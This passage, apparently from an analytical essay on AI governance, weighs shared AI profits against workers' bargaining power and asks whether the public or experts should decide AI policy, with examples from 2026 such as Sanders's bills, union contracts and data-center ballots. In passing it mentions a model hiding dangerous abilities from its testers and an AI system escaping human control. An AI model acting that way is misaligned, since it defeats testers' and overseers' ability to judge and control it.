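In spring 2026, Sanders tried to make the case for cooperation to the American public. His panel on extinction, which Bender and Hanna criticized, included two Chinese experts who joined from China, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Pekingnology published a transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng said nobody had a scientifically proven way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue called the idea of a race between the United States and China inaccurate and proposed joint work on safety standards, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

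Fox News said Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". A *Washington Post* editorial called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

Some suspicion was reasonable. Chinese academics can't freely criticize their government, and Xue described Chinese regulation without mentioning how the state uses AI to watch and censor its citizens. But the panel discussed nothing secret, and the critics mostly attacked cooperation with China without explaining why shared safety standards would harm the United States. The following week, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House and the Chinese government were considering AI as a subject for the coming summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, so the White House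 was apparently open to discussing AI with China itself.

### Whether danger talk changed what governments did

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, amid warnings about frontier models. In February 2025, days after Vance's remarks at a Paris summit about hand-wringing, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not bias or free speech. That June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

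Warnings about AI's dangers helped create these institutes, but those warnings don't easily explain the new names, since both governments were moving away from the language of safety. The governments kept the tests most useful to security agencies. Britain mainly dropped its work on bias, so AI ethics lost more there than AI safety did.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is even harder to blame on warnings of extinction. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military work. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that one designation was unconstitutional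 retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The same ability lets a developer train a model to refuse to help with a coup. If other courts follow this reasoning, companies that build in such refusals may find it harder to sell to the government. The California ruling, by contrast, treats Anthropic's objections as protected speech. Anthropic had itself encouraged the security framing when Amodei urged democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", but it had little say in how the government then used that framing.

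On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the *Washington Examiner* reported. Putting an intelligence chief in charge treats AI as a security matter. Yet three weeks earlier, Trump had called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", and in November he told foreign leaders that he opposed any robust regulation. He may have changed his mind in between, or wanted the force for reasons unrelated to extinction.

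Governments were interested in AI long before these warnings became prominent. The Pentagon began using AI to analyze drone footage in 2017, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the European Union and China describe the threat in increasingly similar terms but govern AI differently. It attributes the difference to their existing institutions, which suggests that how governments describe the threat does not by itself determine their policies.

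Talk of danger probably had more influence on specific proposals. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The timing doesn't prove that the essays inspired the recommendation, since a commission set up to watch China might have reached the same view without them. The commission's internal drafts and correspondence would be better evidence, particularly if they showed members asking for such a program before June 2024.

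## Workers' bargaining power or a share of the profits

Many people who expect AI to replace most workers propose sharing its profits afterwards. Unions and many people in AI ethics want workers to control whether and how employers use AI, and pay is only part of what workers bargain over.

The case for sharing profits starts from the unequal ownership of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that the ability to work is naturally spread out, since each person has only one brain, whereas a few people own most capital and ownership of AI is even more concentrated. If machines did all the paid work, income would go to their owners, and most people would have little to live on unless they received a share.

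### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with an income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket.

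Suppose world product is $100 trillion and a company earns 2% of it, or $2 trillion. Under the illustrative rates, it would owe the following:

| Part of the profit, as a share of world product | Profit in this bracket | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $100 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $900 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| 1% to 2% | $1,000 billion | 20% | $200 billion |
| Total | $2,000 billion | | $209 billion |

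The company would give away about 10.5% of its profit and keep nearly $1.8 trillion. The donation could pay for a great deal of medicine in poor countries, but divided among eight billion people it would come to about $26 each, which could not replace anyone's wages. A company would owe half of any profit above 10% of gross world product, but no company has come close to earning that much.

Signing early would cost little, because a company today has only a small chance of ever earning such profits. O'Keefe and colleagues think this also makes the promise legal, since American courts judge a gift by its likely cost when directors approved it. They accept that taxes might be better, but the clause needs only a company's consent. It could also pay people abroad, such as data workers in Nairobi, while governments spend most tax revenue at home.

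The main weakness is enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company could use accounting tricks to avoid payment or break its promise outright. OpenAI once made a similar promise, capping its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserving anything above that for its nonprofit. Its 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. Whether or not the nonprofit gained from the exchange, the company renegotiated the promise long before it had any windfall to share.

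Competition also discourages companies from sharing profits with their workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose customers include the workers they replace. A firm that automates a job saves the whole wage but loses only a fraction of the worker's spending, because most of it went to other firms. All the firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. Profit-sharing would return some of the lost spending. But if workers spent 80% of the extra income on the firms' products, the firms would have to share 125% of their profits (1 ÷ 0.8) to eliminate the excess automation. In the model, a firm free to choose would share nothing, because it would bear the whole cost while its rivals received much of the benefit.

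### Public wealth funds and basic income

A government could make the sharing compulsory. Altman (2021) suggested an American Equity Fund in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Every year, the fund would collect shares worth 2.5% of each large company's value and cash worth 2.5% of the value of all privately held land. He assumed that American companies worth $50 trillion and land worth $30 trillion would double in value within a decade, and that the tax would then reduce both values by 15%. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5% of it is $3.4 trillion, or roughly $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults.

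Altman's payment would resemble a basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, except that it would be paid partly in shares. He preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can hide profits or move them abroad, and because shareholders want a company to grow. The plan would make everyone an owner, but he also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax, so that voters could not keep awarding themselves more money.

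OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which the company calls "early and exploratory", proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, praises it as more visionary than anything politicians have offered, but notes that it doesn't specify how to pay for the fund. Tech Policy Press called the document a "policymercial", meaning advertising in the form of policy. By July 2026, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, Altman was floating the idea that each leading AI company would hand over 5% of its equity.

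Sanders wants the law to require ten times as much. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a yearly payout of 5% would give every American more than $1,000.

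In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend the bill, which adapts their own proposal. They argue that a tax paid in voting shares gives the public a say that a cash tax would not. They also expect the fund to raise money by selling shares without losing influence, which is doubtful. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares every year to finance the payments, its 50% stake, and the votes that come with it, would fall to about 30% in ten years.

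Trump has discussed stakes that companies would give voluntarily. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such deals to produce nonvoting shares on terms that a later administration could cancel, and suspect that companies would get weaker regulation in return. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that the White House had published no details as of July, and that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's tax as unconstitutional.

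The bill has not become law and, like the superintelligence ban, will lapse when the current Congress ends. But Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% of those surveyed supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Britain has started a £500 million fund to invest in domestic AI companies, and in August Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament, called for a National AI Dividend Fund to share the wealth.

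### What unions have won

Of these plans, only Sanders's would give people much control over how companies use AI, but it would give that control to a national commission, which is unlikely to deal with the software on a particular hospital ward. Unions try to win that control in the workplace.

The Writers Guild of America won the best-known contract after its members went on strike against American film and television studios for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract, a writer could use AI with the studio's consent, but a studio could not require it and had to tell writers if any material it gave them was AI-generated. AI-generated text also could not reduce a writer's credit or the rights that come with an original script. Without that rule, a studio could have generated a poor first draft and then paid a writer a lower rate to revise it. The contract left open whether studios could train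 AI on writers' scripts, and the union reserved the right to object.

Other contracts mix control with compensation. Casino workers in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. This makes replacing them more expensive but doesn't let them refuse it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or appearance. Its 2025 contract with video game companies also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep producing a striking actor's lines. But the protection doesn't help if a company can use a synthetic voice that doesn't copy any particular person.

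The AI Now Institute's report on corporate power describes a campaign by National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses. The nurses object to software that estimates how sick patients are and how many staff a ward needs, because managers can use it to overrule a nurse's judgment or cut staff. In a survey the union published in 2024, half of the nurses said their employer used such software, and more than two-thirds of those said its estimates did not match their own. Nurses who distrusted the software may have been more likely to answer, and a mismatch doesn't show which estimate was right. But a nurse at the bedside may notice that a patient is confused or frightened when the software has no record of it, and a share of the software company's profits would not help that patient.

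Data workers have had a harder time than Hollywood writers. In May 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated content or labeled data for companies including Meta and OpenAI voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. By then, Meta's contractor Sama had stopped moderating content and dismissed its moderators, and Meta had moved the work to another firm. A Kenyan appeals court ruled in 2024 that the dismissed workers could sue Meta, although it had never employed them directly. Studios can't easily replace thousands of experienced writers, but a technology company can move labeling work to another city or country. Data workers would therefore need to organize across borders, or win laws that make technology companies responsible for working conditions at their contractors.

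### How bargaining power steers technology

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that workers' power affects which machines companies build as well as who profits from them. In their account, better technology raises wages if it makes an additional worker more valuable to employers and if workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Early in Britain's Industrial Revolution, textile machines greatly increased output, but most workers' wages barely rose. Wages rose later, as new technologies created more tasks for people and workers gained the vote and legal unions.

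In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could replace workers but could also extend their judgment and help them learn skills faster. They think companies invest too little in the uses that help workers because of poor incentives, past investments that favor further automation, and an ideology that treats automation as the goal. Their remedies, as the Hamilton Project lists them, include prizes for useful designs, stronger antitrust enforcement, a formal role for workers, and taxes that don't favor buying software over hiring and training people. They also want to discourage "expertise theft", for instance through intellectual property rights that stop a company from freely turning its employees' know-how into a product that replaces them.

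Bargaining can change which technology a company chooses. Suppose a call center pays each of its 100 workers $50,000 a year. An automated system would cost $1.5 million and replace 40 of them, saving $2 million, for a gain of $500,000 in the first year. An AI assistant that helps all 100 workers solve harder problems would bring a gain of $300,000. The company would choose automation. If the union had won severance pay of $10,000 for each worker laid off, the gain from automation would fall to $100,000, and the company would choose the assistant.

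A pay raise could have the opposite effect. If the union won everyone a 10% raise, replacing 40 workers would save $2.2 million, and the gain from automation would rise to $700,000. Unions that bargain only over wages may therefore cause their members to be replaced sooner. This is a good reason to bargain over technology too, as the writers did.

The economist Joshua Gans wants technology that makes incomes more equal, but he objects that "pro-worker AI" has no clear meaning. A tool that let nurses do more of what doctors do, for example, could raise nurses' pay and lower doctors'. A regulator subsidizing "pro-worker" tools would struggle to decide which workers counted. Union bargaining partly avoids this problem, because workers don't need a general definition to judge a tool they will have to use. But a union represents its members, so a contract that suits them may hurt workers elsewhere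 or people looking for a first job.

### When nobody needs to be paid to work

Automation weakens the strike threat behind all these contracts. Suppose a company earns $1 million a day and a strike stops 80% of its business. The company loses $800,000 a day, so it has good reason to settle. If AI took over most of the work and a strike stopped only 5% of the business, the company would lose $50,000 a day and could probably hold out longer than the strikers could go without pay. If AI did all the work, there would be no workers left to strike. Someone who expects full automation within a decade can reasonably regard union contracts as temporary protection.

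But a promise to share profits also depends on leverage. People who live on a basic income and do no work the economy needs have little to withhold if the government cuts the payment. They could vote, protest or go to court, but this would help only while the government still respected elections and judges. It might not if political rights depend partly on economic usefulness, as some safety researchers fear. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments could later withhold the wealth they distribute, and want citizens to have economic leverage comparable to workers' present power to withhold labor. For example, if part of the country's computing power could run only with citizens' permission, citizens could refuse permission when payments stopped. This would work only while nobody could override the controls.

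Alaska shows how insecure a payment can be even in a working democracy. Its Permanent Fund has saved oil revenue since 1976 and now holds $91 billion. According to Fortune, its yearly payment to each resident peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. The state constitution protects the money in the fund, but politicians decide how much to pay out. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, which meant that Alaskans had no enforceable right to the fund's income.

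Legal title would be more secure if each person owned shares outright. A government that confiscated them would alarm every other shareholder, so people of modest means would have rich allies. But people who need money would sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers gained control of much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from drawing on their wealth in an emergency.

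Taxation is more flexible, because a legislature can raise the rate as profits grow and tax companies that did not exist when it passed the law. But it can also lower the rate, so supporters would have to defend the tax every year against companies that were becoming richer while workers were losing their ability to strike. Taxes also leave owners free to decide what AI does, so they offer little to nurses who object to how a hospital uses it.

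Early public ownership has an important advantage over taxing the profits later, because the public would acquire its shares and votes while companies still needed workers, customers and permission to build data centers. It could then use the votes to influence how quickly companies automate. A government could capture the fund, though. The bipartisan list in Sanders's bill would make it harder for a president to fill the commission with allies, but commissioners acceptable to both parties could still put growth ahead of caution. Public ownership in one country would also give nothing to workers in other countries.

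None of these arrangements fully replaces the power to strike, because each relies on courts and officials to enforce it. Early ownership seems the best substitute, as long as the public can remove the people who manage it. Redistribution and worker power are therefore less opposed than they appear, since unions could use the leverage they have now to win shares, board seats and a say over technology, instead of accepting higher wages for jobs that may disappear. Workers would benefit from that control even if full automation never comes.

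### What the labor evidence of 2026 can decide

How urgent this is depends on how quickly AI is replacing people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs in records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

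Young workers fared worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more. This is awkward for unions, because an employer can shrink its workforce without breaking layoff rules, and applicants it never hires can't strike. A contract would help those applicants only if it covered hiring or staffing levels.

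The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's argument that the kind of technology matters, but it doesn't establish that worker power determined which kind each occupation got. Some jobs may simply be easier to automate.

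Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown AI to be the cause. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the data don't show how large a part.

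A fall in labor's share of national income is another possible sign that AI is shifting income to owners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* expects the share to fall steeply under full automation. In the United States it began falling long before ChatGPT, and rising rents, weaker unions and growing profits in industries with little competition can also lower it. A further fall would therefore not by itself show that AI was the cause.

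The payroll figures are evidence against the claim that AI had made most workers unnecessary by mid-2026. Employers were still spending trillions of dollars a year on labor, so most workers could still bargain by threatening to withhold theirs. The figures can't show how long that will last. An occupation could lose a tenth of its jobs over several years, then most of the rest in a single year if AI became able to do the last tasks that required a person. Employment figures also can't show whether a government or company would keep paying people it no longer needed.

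## Who should decide: the public or experts

Nurses who want a say over hospital software argue that they and their patients have to live with its decisions. The same argument applies to AI in general, on the view that people have a right to take part in decisions that affect them. Experts might write a rule that serves the public well, but people with no say over it can't correct it when it fails them.

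The argument for letting experts decide is that they know more than the public. Most people don't know enough about biology and machine learning to judge whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Consequentialists add that a wrong answer could kill a great many people. Even Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would create an advisory board of experts.

The two claims would be compatible if experts measured risks and the public decided which to accept, as Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power. But someone has to choose which risks to measure, and that choice depends on what they think is important.

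### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published an argument in 1785 that supports both large electorates and panels of experts. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person independently has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. Condorcet's jury theorem then implies that the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and that its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

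Take three experts who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is therefore right about 90% of the time. If 101 members of the public were each right only 60% of the time, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time, so the public would do better than the experts. But if each were right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

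Shared errors can undo the advantage of a large group even when the average voter is right 60% of the time. Suppose that on a quarter of all questions, a misleading news story lowers everyone's chance of being right to 40%, and that each person is right two-thirds of the time on the rest. The average voter is still right 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 people is right only about 75% of the time, because it is nearly always wrong on the questions with a misleading story. A million voters would do no better. Likewise, if the three experts learned from the same teachers and always made the same mistakes, their panel would be right 80% of the time, no more often than one of them alone.

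The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer. Two neighbors may agree that a data center would bring 50 jobs and raise electricity bills by $10 a month, yet vote differently because one needs a job and the other can barely pay the bill. A majority vote for the data center would mean that most of the town prefers it, but not that the others made a mistake.

### Democratic critiques of AI safety

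In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that research on existential risk has depended too heavily on the values of a small and unusual group. They call the group's main outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism, transhumanism and utilitarianism. They point out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They doubt that most people would regard both as worst-case outcomes, and recommend studying what could cause extinction separately from which futures are worth having.

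Supporters of democratic control give three reasons for it. The first is that the future of humanity concerns everyone, so excluding anyone's views requires a compelling argument. The second is that diverse groups make better judgments. The third is that voters can block extreme measures, since they are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill them.

Cremer and Kemp base their claim about judgment partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. Everyone in the model agrees on what counts as a better solution. The result therefore supports bringing more kinds of people into research on how a catastrophe might happen, but it doesn't show how to resolve disagreements between people who want different futures.

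The argument about extreme measures draws on history. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. One study found that natural disasters killed more people where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disasters' size and severity. Governments that were poorly prepared may have relied more on such powers, so the study doesn't establish that the powers caused the additional deaths, though it counts against assuming that they save lives.

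When Cremer presented an earlier version of *Democratising Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complained that it didn't mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. Voters who protect themselves from catastrophe may still accept risks to people who are not yet born, or who live abroad. Longtermists can say they speak for people who have no vote, although nobody can ask those people whether they agree.

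Defenders of the field also argue that it doesn't need to be representative, because longtermists control a small share of the world's research money and people with other values control the rest, so each group can work on what it thinks others neglect. This is a reasonable defense of a research program, but it is less persuasive once researchers advise governments, because their advice then affects people who don't share their values.

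Cremer also reported that senior scholars had tried to prevent publication because they feared offending funders. Several funders replied that they welcomed such criticism. If that fear is common, agreement among researchers is less reliable, just as a majority is less reliable when its members share the same errors.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. For example, a chatbot might pass every laboratory test and still do harm if a welfare office used it to reject claims without appeal. In an essay earlier that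 year, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks came from the people who control technology.

Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* warned that a broader definition might lead conservatives to see all of AI safety as "woke AI". Some safety problems are also technical under any definition. Studying a welfare office, for example, won't reveal whether a model hides dangerous abilities from its testers. Accepting Lazar and Nelson's criticism means no longer treating technical tests as sufficient, but the tests can continue.

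### Who sits on expert panels

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the best-known attempt to collect expert judgment on AI for governments. More than 100 experts contributed, and a team of over 30 wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the content. Governments and international organizations nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts. The published list of nominating countries includes China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not the United States. Alondra Nelson, Lazar's co-author, was one of the senior advisers. The outside reviewers included 18 companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 30 civil society organizations, but no trade union.

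The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, which leaves decisions to politicians. But the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and omits bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition covered. Bengio explains that the change followed extensive consultation and avoids duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. This division of labor is sensible, but a government relying on the report alone would learn little about the harms central to AI ethics.

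Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a more formal procedure, the Delphi method. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through invitations, referrals and a public self-nomination form. In September 2025 the experts rated the AI risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In October and November they saw the group's ratings and other experts' anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, but seeing the group's answers makes their judgments less independent.

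The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to something like democracy. The five risks they judged most severe included AI's dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and concentrated power, at 18%, so this panel, at least, took the concerns of structural critics into account.

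To qualify, people needed either at least two years in a relevant role (at an AI laboratory, think tank or university, for example) or at least three substantial research contributions. A moderator in Nairobi who had spent five years removing violent content would probably not have qualified. About 68% of the experts were men, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

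The experts judged the public and AI users most vulnerable to AI's risks, and AI developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. One expert said that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". This is a good reason not to blame them for the harm, and a structural critic would add that it is also a reason to give them more leverage, a remedy the study did not cover.

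Some people in AI safety also worry about leaving decisions to insiders. In a LessWrong discussion of *Principles for the AGI Race*, a commenter imagined a government going ahead with a dangerous system when only company employees and about ten chosen advisers had studied the safety case. The commenter thought this might make them the villains. Another participant agreed but warned that public discourse is "sometimes very insane".

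### Arnstein's ladder

Inviting the public to take part doesn't necessarily give it any power. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American housing department on citizen participation, made this point in a 1969 article that ranked types of participation on a ladder of eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people's support or to cure them of their objections. The table gives the other six, with examples from AI.

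| Rung | What the public can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen control | Make the decision | A city's ban on data centers that only its voters can repeal |
| Delegated power | Hold a veto or most of the authority | An Ohio city's rule that voters must approve very large developments |
| Partnership | Share the decision through negotiation | The Hollywood writers' contract on AI |
| Placation | Win a concession while others keep the final say | Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution |
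| Consultation | Give opinions that others may ignore | California's public deliberation on AI |
| Informing | Learn what others have decided | A company's published safety report |

Anthropic ran its experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative of the population, what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on other people's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant proposals, kept rules that had support across the main groups of opinion, and turned them into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

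Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report that the two models scored about the same on tests of language and mathematics, and that people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including disability and race.

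The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. In 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic decided what to ask, which answers to combine and what to adopt, so the experiment belongs on the placation rung. The researchers also kept only rules with broad support, and so avoided the disagreements that are hardest to settle.

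California's current deliberation on AI may have more influence because the state runs it, through an online program for collecting residents' views called Engaged California. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state departments to incorporate the findings into their work under the same order. The order goes further than a promise to listen, but officials will decide how to incorporate the findings, so this is still consultation unless residents can make them change a policy.

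In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues object that companies can collect people's opinions, and even their unpaid work, to make a product look legitimate without giving those people any control over it. They call this "participation-washing". In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues also warn that companies can co-opt participation, but they describe better cases too. In one, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings from its community to build speech-recognition tools and kept control of the data, so outside companies could not simply take it.

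Anthropic's experiment deserves this criticism as a way of governing AI, but less so as research, because it produced evidence that the public could choose the rules. A company that accepted this evidence could commit in advance to adopting the rules the public chose, within stated limits, or explain publicly why it had refused.

### The data-center ballots

In November 2026, American voters used a much higher rung of the ladder when they decided ballot measures on data centers. News reports commonly said that 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers had passed, but counts differ, and some of the measures favored data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, counted 41 measures on November 3. Voters approved 27 that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have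 decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reached 46 of 47 by including votes from earlier in the year. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, used a separate tracker that counted 47 measures on November 3 alone, and also found that the side favoring restrictions had won 46.

By either count, voters sided against data centers almost everywhere. According to Lundry's figures, about 73% of some 260,000 votes favored restrictions. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters overturned their council's decision to rezone land for data centers, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that did not mention data centers but required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

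Some of these votes, including several in Illinois, were only advisory, but others were binding. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for developments that use large amounts of land, electricity or water. In an earlier vote in Monterey Park, California, 86% of the ballots counted by the next day favored a ban that only another public vote can overturn, according to Governing.

The results are much weaker evidence of what people think about AI itself. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Lundry concludes that the election was about the cost of living. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the results to anger over pollution and utility bills, and to years of work by Black environmental organizers. Residents know a good deal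 about these local effects, so the case for letting them decide is strong. But keeping out a data center doesn't give a town any say over a model that a company trains in another state.

Giella reports that Sanders called the results an "unmistakable message" to Congress. In the same speech, Sanders said he was not an expert and Congress should listen to people who were. He could appeal to both the public and experts because he believed both supported stricter control of AI.

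### When the public wants something else

Voters don't always support what critics in AI ethics want. In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which let the police try out new surveillance technology for a year before city legislators approved rules for it. An opponent of police surveillance could reply that the people the police watch most should have more say than people they rarely stop, or that no majority may vote away a minority's rights. These are good replies, but they limit majority rule. Someone also has to enforce rights, usually judges, who are specialists and often unelected.

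People in AI safety face the same problem when voters accept a risk that researchers consider intolerable. Residents might welcome a data center in return for cheap electricity even if the center were used to train a dangerous model. A safety researcher could answer that the town has no right to accept the risk for everyone else, since an uncontrollable system would threaten people who had no vote there. The researcher would also be appealing to the rights of affected people. That argument applies equally to a company that accepts the risk for them, and it doesn't show that experts should decide alone.

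The public can also be more cautious than experts want. Cremer and Kemp note that many people complain that citizens are far too risk-averse about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and they present this as evidence that voters can restrain dangerous projects. An energy expert could reply that opposition to nuclear plants kept coal plants open, and that smoke from the coal plants killed people. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) raises a similar worry that local opposition could slow the United States in the race for AI supremacy. A safety researcher who wants that race to slow down would see this as a benefit, even if voters were thinking only of their electricity bills.

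Who should decide depends partly on how easily a mistake can be corrected. A town that regrets a ban can vote to repeal it, but it may be impossible to undo the release of an AI system that escapes human control. This is a reason to give the public a veto over dangerous projects, even if it sometimes uses the veto unwisely. But a veto could also delay a cure, and the patients who would miss out on it have a claim to be heard too.

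## Competition and civil-rights law or capability thresholds

Structural critics in AI ethics usually want antitrust enforcement, which limits companies' power over markets, and stronger civil-rights law. People in AI safety more often want capability thresholds, which are levels of computing power or measured ability above which a model's developer has extra legal duties.

| | What triggers it | Who enforces it in the United States | What harm it can reach |
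|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law | A merger, agreement or business practice that harms competition | The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states, and injured companies or customers | High prices, excluded rivals, dependence on a few suppliers |
| Civil-rights law | Discrimination or, in newer laws, an automated decision about a person | Government agencies, state attorneys general and often the person harmed | A lost job, loan or home |
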